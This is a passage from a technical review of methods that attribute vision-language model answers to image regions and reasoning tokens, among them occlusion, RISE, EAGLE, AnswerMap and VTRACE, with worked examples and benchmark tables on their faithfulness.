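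Pair scores also can't fully describe effects that need three or more tokens. Suppose a similarity rises by 1 only when "red", "bus" and a patch of the bus are all visible. Each pair then has an interaction of 1 when the third token is visible and 0 when it is hidden. At $p = 0.5$, all three pairs score 0.5, as if each had an effect of its own. Scoring every group of three tokens would distinguish this three-token effect from separate pair effects, but even 64 tokens form 41,664 such groups.

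Attributing written answers takes even more computation. A model like LLaVA processes the image and the question together in the language model, so there are no separate vectors to recombine. CLIP could produce 200,000 similarities from 1,200 encoder runs, but scoring as many combinations with LLaVA would require 200,000 runs of the language model. ProxySHAP's reduction in computation would be more valuable here than it is for CLIP.

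With teacher forcing, a longer answer doesn't require more masked inputs, but each answer token needs its own set of pair scores. For LLaVA-1.5, a 100-token answer would have about 17 million pair scores. Explaining the probability of the whole answer would need only one set, but it wouldn't show which pair affected which word.

No published method appears to have calculated word–patch interactions for every token of a long written answer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reduces a generated answer to one number, based on the probability the model assigns to the original wording after masking. The paper applies this to a vision-language model, but scores interactions between image patches rather than between patches and words.

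## Masking the image and watching the answer

Masking methods hide part of an image, run the model again and measure how far the probability of its original answer falls. A fall is direct evidence that the hidden part affected the answer, and this evidence doesn't depend on how attention weights or gradients are interpreted. It is difficult to choose what to hide and what to put in its place.

### Occlusion and RISE

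Occlusion is the simplest version. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used it on image classifiers in 2014. It covers one region with a grey square, records the target, uncovers the region and moves on to the next. With $V$ as the set of all regions and $f$ as the target, region $i$ scores

$$f(V) - f(V \setminus \{i\})$$

In the street photograph, covering the bus lowers the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.40, so the bus scores 0.50. The street scores 0.25 and the sky 0.05. An 8-by-8 grid takes 65 runs, one for each cell and one for the full image.

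RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many regions at once. It runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and scores each region by the average target over the copies that show it. The street photograph has eight possible masks. If all are equally likely, the bus scores (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.75, the street 0.61 and the sky 0.54. The sky's score looks high because half of the copies that show the sky also show the bus, so only the differences between regions are informative.

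### Searching for the best blur

Xing and colleagues search for a mask instead of trying fixed or random ones. As noted earlier, they explain only the answer tokens whose log-probability drops by more than a threshold when they blur the image. With $X$ as the photograph and $\tilde{X}$ as the fully blurred copy, the drop for token $y_t$ is

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{X}, y_{<t})$$

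This is the log-likelihood ratio, and the tokens' ratios add up to the ratio for the whole answer. With the probabilities given earlier for "The bus is red", the four words score 0.05, 0.02, 0 and 2.20. Only "red" would pass a reasonable threshold. The target $f$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that pass.

The rule always leaves out the first token, whose probability often falls because it decides how the sentence begins. The rule, if taken literally, would leave nothing to explain in a one-word answer.

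The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with its blurred version:

$$\Phi(M) = M \odot X + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{X}$$

The method then adjusts $M$ step by step to minimise

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t}\lVert 1-M\rVert_2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{BTV}(M)$$

A good mask makes the answer unlikely when it blurs the chosen region, and keeps the answer likely when only that region is sharp. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the region small, and BTV keeps the mask smooth. The $\lambda_2$ term fades as the step number $t$ rises and makes the early search more stable. Without these three terms, a mask that blurs only the bus scores log 0.40 − log 0.60 = −0.41. One that blurs only the sky scores log 0.85 − log 0.20 = 1.45, which is much worse.

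The search builds on iGOS++, a method for image classifiers that optimises separate masks for deletion and insertion. Using one mask for both reduced the time per example from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but made most scores slightly worse.

On LLaVA-OneVision, a model that processes images at several resolutions, the method scored 0.305 for deletion and 0.778 for insertion on the MMVP question set. The 2021 relevancy rules scored 0.528 and 0.589. On LLaVA-1.5, the method narrowly beat the best alternative, scoring 0.366 against 0.401 for deletion and 0.811 against 0.805 for insertion.

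The maps sometimes explained a mistake. When LLaVA-OneVision gave the colour of a flower's petals as yellow, the map highlighted the pistil. But the maps for LLaVA-1.5 had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the human maps in VQA-HAT, so they tended to be brighter where people saw less useful evidence. The models may have used different evidence from people, or the search may have found patterns of blur that happen to disrupt the model.

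### Measuring the language prior

The log-likelihood ratio can also reveal a language prior. Xing and colleagues counted the answers whose probability fell by less than 30% when they blurred the whole image:

| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Cambrian | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

All three benchmarks are meant to include only questions that need the image. MMVP tests images that CLIP fails to tell apart. It has 300 questions, so LLaVA-1.5 gave about 76 answers that hardly depended on the details of the picture. The language prior is the most likely explanation, but for some questions blurring may have left enough colour and shape to answer.

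The comparison between models is less certain, because a long answer has more tokens whose probabilities can fall. If ten tokens each become 10% less likely, the whole answer becomes 65% less likely. A model that writes longer answers could therefore seem to depend more on the image.

The search for a mask works poorly when the answer is almost as probable with the blurred image as with the original. Xing and colleagues therefore tested their maps only on questions where blurring clearly changed the answer's probability in every model. Those questions made up 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. The deletion and insertion scores above therefore don't cover the questions where the language prior was strongest.

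### Adding segments one at a time

EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, needs no gradients. It divides the image into segments of similar colour and texture, usually 64, and ranks them by sufficiency plus necessity. The objective $F$ given earlier for a single target token extends to any chosen set $T$ of answer tokens. The sufficiency part, which the researchers call the insight score, is

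$$s_{\text{insight}}(S) = \sum_{t \in T} P(y_t \mid S, y_{<t})$$

and the necessity score is

$$s_{\text{necessity}}(S) = \sum_{t \in T}\bigl(1 - P(y_t \mid V \setminus S, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of visible segments in one case and hidden segments in the other. The prompt stays the same throughout.

EAGLE can't try every possible set, so it searches greedily. It tests each segment alone and keeps the one with the highest total. It then tests each remaining segment together with those already kept, adds the one that gives the highest total, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. In the street photograph, the bus scores 1.20, the street 0.65 and the sky 0.35, so the bus comes first. Adding the street raises the total to 1.65, while adding the sky raises it only to 1.35, so the street comes next.

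Ranking $n$ segments this way takes $\tfrac{1}{2}n^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}n$ steps, or 2,080 for 64 segments. Each step needs two runs of the model, one with the selected segments alone and one with everything else, for a total of 4,160 runs. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar count of 4,090 to 4,250 runs per image for greedy search on two vision-language models.

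Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM, which combines gradients with activations, Xing and colleagues' method, and Li and colleagues' TAM. The results below are for object names in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions. The localisation column shows how often the brightest point was inside the object's box.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Localisation | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
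| LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 22% | 25 s | 44 GB |
| Optimised blur | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67% | 53 s | 82 GB |
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 54% | 5 s | 19 GB |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 78% | 436 s | 18 GB |

EAGLE did best on every measure except speed, taking over seven minutes per explanation. It also worked on older models. On LLaVA-1.5, its brightest point was in the right box 81% of the time, compared with 18% for TAM.

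The advantage was much smaller for whole answers to MMVP questions. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE's insertion score was 0.782, against 0.751 for the best alternative. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers depend more on reasoning and language priors. Many words in the answers also follow from the question, so no ranking of image regions could change their probabilities by much.

### Removing the cause of a hallucination

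Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to look for the part of an image that misled a model. They tested this on RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE questions about whether an object is present. When the model wrongly answered "yes", they explained the probability of "no", and the reverse for a wrong "no". They then removed image segments until the model gave the right answer.

For all three models, EAGLE corrected more than twice as many answers as the best alternative when it could remove at most 10% of the segments. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't there, and EAGLE traced the mistake to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon lying partly under a fork. When the researchers removed the head of the fork, the model found the spoon.

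The fork example is convincing because removing the obstruction made the spoon easier to recognise. In other cases, a corrected answer is weaker evidence, because a search that tries thousands of changes to make the correct answer more likely may find one that works for an unrelated reason. The search also requires the correct answer in advance, so it can only diagnose mistakes that are already known.

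### Two dogs and one question

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on grass and the question is "Is there a dog?" The model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 if at least one dog is visible, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

| Region | "Yes" with the region hidden | "Yes" with the region alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right dog | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grass | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both dogs | 0.05 | 0.95 |

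Occlusion gives each dog a score of zero, the same as the grass, because the other dog is still visible. A sufficiency map highlights both dogs. The maps differ, but both are correct, because either dog is sufficient for the answer and so neither is necessary. This hidden redundancy is common in photographs, where the parts of a single large object can also substitute for each other.

The question "Are there two dogs?" reverses the pattern. A necessity map highlights both dogs because hiding either one changes the answer, but a sufficiency map is blank because neither dog alone is enough for a "yes".

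RISE works better than occlusion on the original question because its random masks sometimes hide one dog and show the other. When each region is visible half the time, each dog scores 0.95 and the grass scores 0.73.

EAGLE's combined objective also ranks the regions correctly. Each dog first scores 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, and the grass scores 0.10. Once EAGLE has selected one dog, adding the other raises the total to 1.90, because nothing that remains supports a "yes", while adding the grass would leave it at 1.00. Sufficiency alone would not distinguish the second dog from the grass at this step.

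The heat map can still be misleading. In the published algorithm, each segment's brightness is that of the segment ranked just before it, minus the size of the change in $F$. The second dog would therefore be 0.90 darker than the first and have the same brightness as the grass, although it ranks second. In cases like this, the ranking is more informative than the colours.

### Asking about one strip at a time

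*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a cheaper way to measure sufficiency. The method cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether it contains the thing in question. It takes the probability of "yes" relative to "no" from the first token of each answer. Each cell of the map is the product of the result for its row and the result for its column:

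$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose the method cuts an image into two rows and two columns, and a dog is in the top left quarter. If the rows score 0.9 and 0.1 and the columns 0.8 and 0.2, multiplying them gives the dog's quarter 0.72 and the others 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion and thousands for RISE. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the method took 0.41 seconds and occlusion took 1.80.

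The paper tests these maps in two ways. In the agreement test, the model points to a cell containing a described object, and the score is the probability that the map is brighter at that cell than at a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test greys out the eight brightest of the 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with agreement measured on 800 descriptions from RefCOCOg and deletion on questions about text in images (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

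| Method | Agreement | Changed, TextVQA | Changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Relevancy rules | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The deletion results are good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered. But on three other models, deleting the regions AnswerMap highlighted changed at most 0.8 percentage points more TextVQA answers than deleting those occlusion highlighted, so AnswerMap's main advantage in this test is that it takes less compute.

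The agreement test is weaker evidence. Both the strips and the pointing require the model to locate something, so a high score shows that the model is consistent about an object's location, but not that the location affected its answer to another question.

AnswerMap also never uses the original answer. The map for "What colour is the bus?" would be the same whether the model answered "red" or "blue", so it can't show what supported one colour over the other. It can't detect a language prior either. The paper argues that the map must depend on the image, because the question is the same for every strip. That is true, but the model's answer may not depend on the image. The map's highest value didn't predict whether the answer had needed the image, scoring 0.49 where chance is 0.5.

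One result supports Chen and colleagues' warning about comparing only the full image with a blank one. For some TextVQA questions, Qwen3-VL-4B kept its correct answer when the whole image was missing. Greying out AnswerMap's region still changed 22% of these answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. One possible reason is that half of a printed word can suggest a different word, whereas without an image the model has to guess from the question.

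### What the strips miss

Multiplying row scores by column scores causes errors when two matching objects are in different rows and columns. If one dog is at the top left of the image and another is at the bottom right, both rows and both columns score high. If each scores 0.9, all four quarters score 0.81, including the two with no dog.

A strip can also be too thin for the model to recognise anything in it. *AnswerMap* measured agreement on a second scale, where zero is chance. The score rose from 0.75 with two rows and two columns to 1.46 with six of each, then fell to 1.14 with eight and 0.22 with forty. Multiplying a map made with three rows and three columns by one made with five of each gave 1.50. This takes 16 queries, as many as eight rows and eight columns, but scores higher because the wider strips keep some context while the boundaries of the two grids together mark out smaller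 cells.

Relations between distant objects are harder to handle. If the question is about the dog looking at a ball, and the ball is in a different row and column, no single strip shows both, so each strip can only show that a dog or a ball is present. EAGLE can eventually place both in the same visible set, but its greedy search may not try them together early.

### Answers to unfamiliar images

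A model rarely sees photographs with grey squares or missing segments during training, so its answer may change because of the mask itself. The size of this problem depends on what fills the masked area. Xing and colleagues reported an insertion score on MMVP of 0.811 with a blurred image as the baseline, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. Part of the difference may come from the scale, which sets each baseline to zero.

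In the AnswerMap deletion test, by contrast, grey and blurred cells changed almost the same share of TextVQA answers, 53.4% and 54.0%. The choice of fill probably matters more when it covers more of the image. This test replaces only an eighth of the image, while an insertion test starts with all of it filled.

The opposite problem is that removing evidence may not change the model's answer. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has edited it out. In one open model, the hidden state distinguished edited images from originals better than the answer did. An occlusion score of zero can therefore mean that the model detected that the part was missing but still answered as it would for a typical object.

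*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern in driving scenes. It pairs questions that have enough visual evidence with versions that lack it, where the model should decline to answer. Gemma-4-12B handled both versions correctly in 44% of pairs. A model can also locate the evidence without depending on it when it answers. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B located all the evidence 52% of the time but handled both versions correctly in only 1% of pairs.

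Masking a region of an image can change the probability of an answer without changing the answer itself. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers "yes", but a masking score computed from probabilities captures the drop. The score still can't distinguish a model that didn't use the region from one that inferred what was behind the mask.

### When earlier words give the answer away

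Teacher forcing keeps the answer fixed while the image changes, but it also gives the model the earlier words of that answer. In the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas", hiding the fruit may hardly lower the probability of "bananas", because "banana tree" already suggests it.

The low score is correct, because teacher forcing measures only how much the image added once the earlier words were in place. The fruit may still have influenced the caption by leading the model to write "banana tree". When the model mentions an object several times, the first mention is usually the best one to explain. In the hallucination test, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the model to start with "yes" or "no" and explaining only that token.

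### Scores that reward their own objective

Deletion and insertion scores favour methods that optimise for them. EAGLE's insight score is the height of the insertion curve at each step, and its necessity score is one minus the height of the deletion curve. Summing $F$ over all steps gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, apart from scaling and a constant. Xing and colleagues optimise their mask for almost the same two quantities.

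Chen and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions makes this visible:

| What EAGLE searches for | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Optimizing each half of the objective mainly improves the score that measures that half. A high score therefore confirms that the search succeeded, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same regions in an unmasked photograph, because the search and the test use the same segments, fill and target.

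EAGLE also localises better, although localisation measures plausibility. A stronger test of faithfulness would use a different intervention from the search, such as another fill or an edited photograph. The AnswerMap deletion test comes closer to this, because AnswerMap builds its map by showing regions alone and the test then removes them. Occlusion resembles the deletion test more than AnswerMap does, but it still didn't win. One reason may be that occlusion hides cells one at a time, so redundancy between cells affects it more than it affects a test that removes eight together.

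Tests can also favour a method because of how much of the input it keeps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows this for a text-model test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. The test is meant to avoid all-or-nothing masks, but a method with higher scores overall keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients about 18, and the random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089.

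Their solution is to compare methods at the same expected share of retained words, $\pi$. For $m$ words, it raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ that gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 keep 41% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores stay in the same order but become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which keep 60%.

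With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, as they should. In the counterpart test, which removes important words, random scores still beat two or three of the eight real methods. The real methods mostly did better than random only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order or the models needed more context.

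Image tests often control for this by removing the same area for every method, as the AnswerMap test does. Equal areas can still contain very different amounts of information, since one patch may show a face and another a clear sky. Removing equal areas also doesn't correct for methods that optimise the score directly.

### A better starting point for the search

Greedy search can miss the best small set of regions, because it never reconsiders its early choices. In the "Are there two dogs?" example, a search for sufficiency gains nothing by adding either dog first, so it may start with the grass. Gu and colleagues address this in two ways:

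- CoPAIR merges the segments into larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the greedy search from the best result.
- TRACE searches for a set of exactly $k$ segments. It samples many such sets, keeps those that make the target most likely, and samples the segments in them more often in the next round.

The gains over plain greedy search were small on vision-language models. Starting the search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score on POPE from 0.931 to 0.935 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.915 to 0.917 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The number of runs fell by about 4%. On RePOPE, the score rose from 0.768 to 0.786 for LLaVA-1.5 but fell slightly for Qwen. With a CLIP image classifier, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 while deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. TRACE had chosen its sets for sufficiency alone, so this is another case of a method doing better on the metric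 that matches its objective.

TRACE is more useful when a complete ranking isn't necessary. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a single mask took about 16 seconds, and masking corrected 94.44% of the model's RePOPE errors (255 of 270). On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it corrected 96.00% (288 of 300). The best method that didn't search over segments corrected 73% on Qwen and 70% on LLaVA.

These rates are less convincing as evidence about causes. TRACE tries many masks and keeps the one that makes the correct answer most likely, so it selects for something close to success. When the model reports an object that isn't in the image, hiding most of the image may also be enough to produce a "no". Random masks of the same size would be the right comparison.

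### Models behind an interface

Masking is the only one of the three families of methods that can work on closed models, whose weights and internal values are not available. But the masking method of Xing and colleagues cannot be used on these models because it adjusts the mask using gradients. EAGLE needs the probability of each word in a fixed answer under many altered images, so the interface must be able to score text the user supplies, unless the target is only the first token.

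*AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and the paper demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol, a closed OpenAI model, through its API. When the question was about a truck with the number 14 on a snow bank, the resulting 8-by-8 map covered two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids narrowed the map to the right truck but raised the number of calls from 16 to 58. The paper reports only single examples for GPT-6-sol, without the agreement and deletion tests it reports for open models.

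If an interface returns no probabilities, a method has to compare the written answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for text models with a version of LIME, an older perturbation method, by scoring how much the generated text degrades when part of the prompt is missing. The same approach could work with images, but it would miss a region if masking it lowered the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing the written answer. Asking repeatedly with random sampling would estimate the probability, but it would require many more calls for every mask.

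## Tracing evidence through written reasoning: VTRACE

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is given the street photograph and writes "The vehicle in the centre is a bus and its paint is red, so the answer is red." When it generates the last word, it can copy "red" from its own earlier text without attending to the image. A method that traces the answer back only one step will credit the earlier "red" and give almost no credit to the part of the image showing the bus.

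Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, found this pattern in the text model Qwen3-8B. They gave it a chain of variable assignments scattered through a longer text and used AttnLRP to explain the answer. In a single example, the reasoning tokens' share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in four language models. The models usually state the answer in their reasoning before giving it formally, so the final answer tokens are nearly certain and there is little left to explain.

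### Earlier methods for text

One solution is to trace the answer back to the reasoning, then the reasoning back to the input. Doing this separately for every reasoning token is slow, so Pan and colleagues' FlashTrace treats the reasoning as one block. The first pass scores how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. The second traces a weighted sum of the reasoning tokens, using the first pass's scores as weights. If the first pass assigns 0.2 to the input and 0.8 to the reasoning, and the second assigns half of its credit to the input, the input's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

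FlashTrace explained 5,000 generated tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. But the extra pass hardly affected faithfulness. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the deletion score was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it. A slower version that traced each reasoning token separately did better, at 0.116, so treating the reasoning as one block may lose useful detail.

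In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) keep the steps separate but work with sentences instead of tokens. They use an existing attribution method to measure how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, then rescale the scores to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. With the scores in a matrix $A$, the formula $A(I-A)^{-1}$ adds up the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. In their main deletion tests, this method beat direct attribution in all 80 comparisons.

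FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, builds a similar graph from attention weights and removes paths that never reach the answer. With $W_{ik}$ as the weight from token $i$ to a later token $k$, and $h(k)$ as the total influence that reaches the answer from $k$, the new weight is

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}, \qquad h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

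If a token passes 0.6 to a word with $h = 0$ and 0.2 to a word with $h = 0.5$, then $h(i)$ is 0.1 and the new weights are 0 and 1.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores on school mathematics problems by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and letting the model regenerate its response. Blocking the highest-scoring tokens changed the answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-scoring ones. Many of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names.

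### Scoring each pair of tokens

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, applies path tracing to vision-language models. It runs the model once on the image, the question and the finished response, and estimates how much each token contributed to every later one.

In each layer, attention adds an update $\Delta_j$ to token $j$. Every earlier token $i$ contributes its value vector, multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$ and converted to the model's full width. If $f_i$ is the converted value vector, VTRACE first subtracts the average for the same kind of input:

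$$\tilde{f}_i = f_i - \bar{f}$$

For an image token, $\bar{f}$ is the average over all image tokens, and for a prompt token, it is the average over the prompt's text. Subtracting $\bar{f}$ leaves what distinguishes a token from others of its kind. VTRACE doesn't do this for the generated words.

The score for a pair measures how far the remaining vector points in the direction of the update:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\left(\sum_h \alpha_{ji}\;\tilde{f}_i \cdot \Delta_j\right)^{+}}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

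Here $L$ is the number of layers, the inner sum runs over the heads, and the plus sign sets negative totals to zero.

Suppose an image has two patches with vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), each with an attention weight of 0.2. The update to the word "badge" is (4, 3), which includes contributions from other tokens. Without subtracting the patches' average vector, the patches score 0.2 × 25 / 5 = 1.0 and 0.2 × 7 / 5 = 0.28. The average is (4, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first patch then scores 0.2 × 9 / 5 = 0.36, and the second's negative score is set to zero.

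Subtracting the average makes the patch with specific information stand out, but it can also remove real evidence. If the answer depends on something every patch shows, such as the colour of a uniform wall, the subtraction removes most of it.

### Adding up every path

The matrix $W$ contains only direct contributions. To include indirect ones, VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat{W}$ and adds up all its powers:

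$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Each power of $\hat{W}$ covers paths of one length, so $\hat{W}^2$ covers every path through one intermediate token. The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens, so no path can be longer than the sequence. An optional factor gives longer paths less weight, but Yuan and colleagues got the best results without it.

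In this example, a patch can reach the answer directly or through two reasoning words. The scores are not divided by the largest entry.

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Patch → answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Patch → "wearing" → answer | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Patch → "badge" → answer | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| All paths | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 | 0.65 |

Direct attribution gives the patch a score of 0.05, following only the best path gives it 0.30, and the full sum gives it 0.65. A background patch with a direct score of 0.08 and no other paths would rank above it under direct attribution but below it under the other two methods.

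Yuan and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of an officer, where information from the officer's cap reaches the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The decisive patch, which shows the cap, ranks 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the best path and 2nd when VTRACE adds up all paths.

VTRACE uses the same formula for $R$ as Walker and Ewetz, apart from the direction of the arrows, but rescales the scores differently. Walker and Ewetz make each generated sentence's incoming scores sum to 1, so adding paths splits a fixed amount of credit. VTRACE divides every score by the largest one, which changes the balance between short and long paths. In the example, the largest score is 0.6. Dividing by it raises the direct contribution from 0.05 to 0.083 and the indirect total from 0.60 to 1.67, which increases the ratio of indirect to direct from 12 to 20. An unusually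 large or small maximum could therefore affect the whole ranking.

The paths also simplify what happens inside the model. VTRACE averages $W$ over layers, so a path can combine a step in layer 30 with a later step in layer 5, even though information can't move back down through the layers unless the model writes it out as a word. Like the relevancy rules, the matrix has no term for the feed-forward networks.

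Finally, VTRACE gives each token $r$ a single score:

$$u_r = \left(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\right)\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} R_{rj}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the generated tokens being explained. The first factor is larger for tokens that receive more from earlier tokens, and the second is what the token contributes to the tokens in $\mathcal{A}$. If two patches both contribute 0.65 but one also receives 1.0 from earlier patches, their scores are 0.65 and 1.30. The first factor could favour tokens that come late in the input, since more tokens come before them. The published ablations don't test it separately.

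### Bringing image tokens up the ranking

When the model counted two dogs, IFR and FlashTrace were the only methods with no image patches in their top ten, whereas VTRACE had seven.

Part of the difference comes from adding up the paths. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the answer's credit went to the image as they included longer paths:

| Paths included | Image's share of credit |
|---|---|
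| Direct only | 0.7% |
| Up to two steps | 1.6% |
| Up to eight steps | 6.2% |
| All | 8.5% |

IFR assigned 1.0% of the credit to the image. Direct scores also concentrate on nearby tokens. On average, 58% of a generated token's direct credit went to the 20 tokens before it. When VTRACE included all paths, 75% of the credit went to tokens more than 20 positions back.

The other part is calibration, which rescales the image scores according to how much the model depended on the image as a whole. VTRACE masks the image, the prompt text and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Two-player Shapley values turn these three drops into an image share $s$. The method then multiplies every image score by

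$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{text}} u_j}{\sum_{\text{image}} u_i}$$

Suppose the raw scores add up to 2 for the image and 18 for the text, but masking gives the image a share of 30%. Then $\lambda$ is (0.3 / 0.7) × (18 / 2), or about 3.9. The image total rises to 7.7, which is 30% of the new sum. The patches' ranking relative to each other doesn't change.

VTRACE skips this step if either Shapley value is zero or negative. That can happen when an image makes the response less likely, so the ranking stays uncalibrated in some cases where the image and the text conflict.

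### Tests against seven methods

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual questions: MMStar, MathVista, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and VisualPuzzles. The sets cover general questions about images, college exam questions, geometry and logic puzzles. The model wrote one response of up to 2,048 tokens to each question, and every method explained that same response.

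The tests removed or restored the input tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked. They blurred image regions and replaced question words with padding. At each step, they measured the geometric mean probability of the response tokens. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's averages over the six sets, calculated from the published scores. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, and HETA uses second-order gradients.

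| Method | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
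| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE did best on all six sets, both for image tokens alone and for joint rankings. Rollout, AttnLRP and FlashTrace were almost tied on insertion for image tokens, and FlashTrace clearly led the other two only in joint rankings.

The results were similar on Qwen3-VL-4B and on the 2B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5, with a few exceptions. On VisualPuzzles, for instance, attention rollout had a slightly better image-only insertion score than VTRACE on InternVL3.5-8B (0.622 against 0.617). In a separate comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE's joint deletion score was 0.171 for correct answers and 0.176 for wrong ones, so VTRACE seems to work about as well when the model's answer is wrong.

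VTRACE is also fast. It took a median of 0.24 seconds to explain one part of the response and 0.26 seconds to explain every generated token. The times are close because all the explanations use the same matrix. At around 3,000 tokens, VTRACE needed 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP.

The comparison leaves out GLIMPSE and EAGLE. EAGLE would be especially hard to beat on these scores, and even a small comparison would show how much faithfulness VTRACE loses to gain speed.

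The scoring also misses evidence against the response. If removing a token makes the response more likely, the test keeps the curve at its previous lowest value. VTRACE misses this evidence too, because it sets negative contributions to zero. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs when explaining text models. It measures how masking the chosen prompt tokens changes the log-probability of a fixed response, then splits that change into positive and negative scores that add up to it. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 text tasks.

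### What each part contributes

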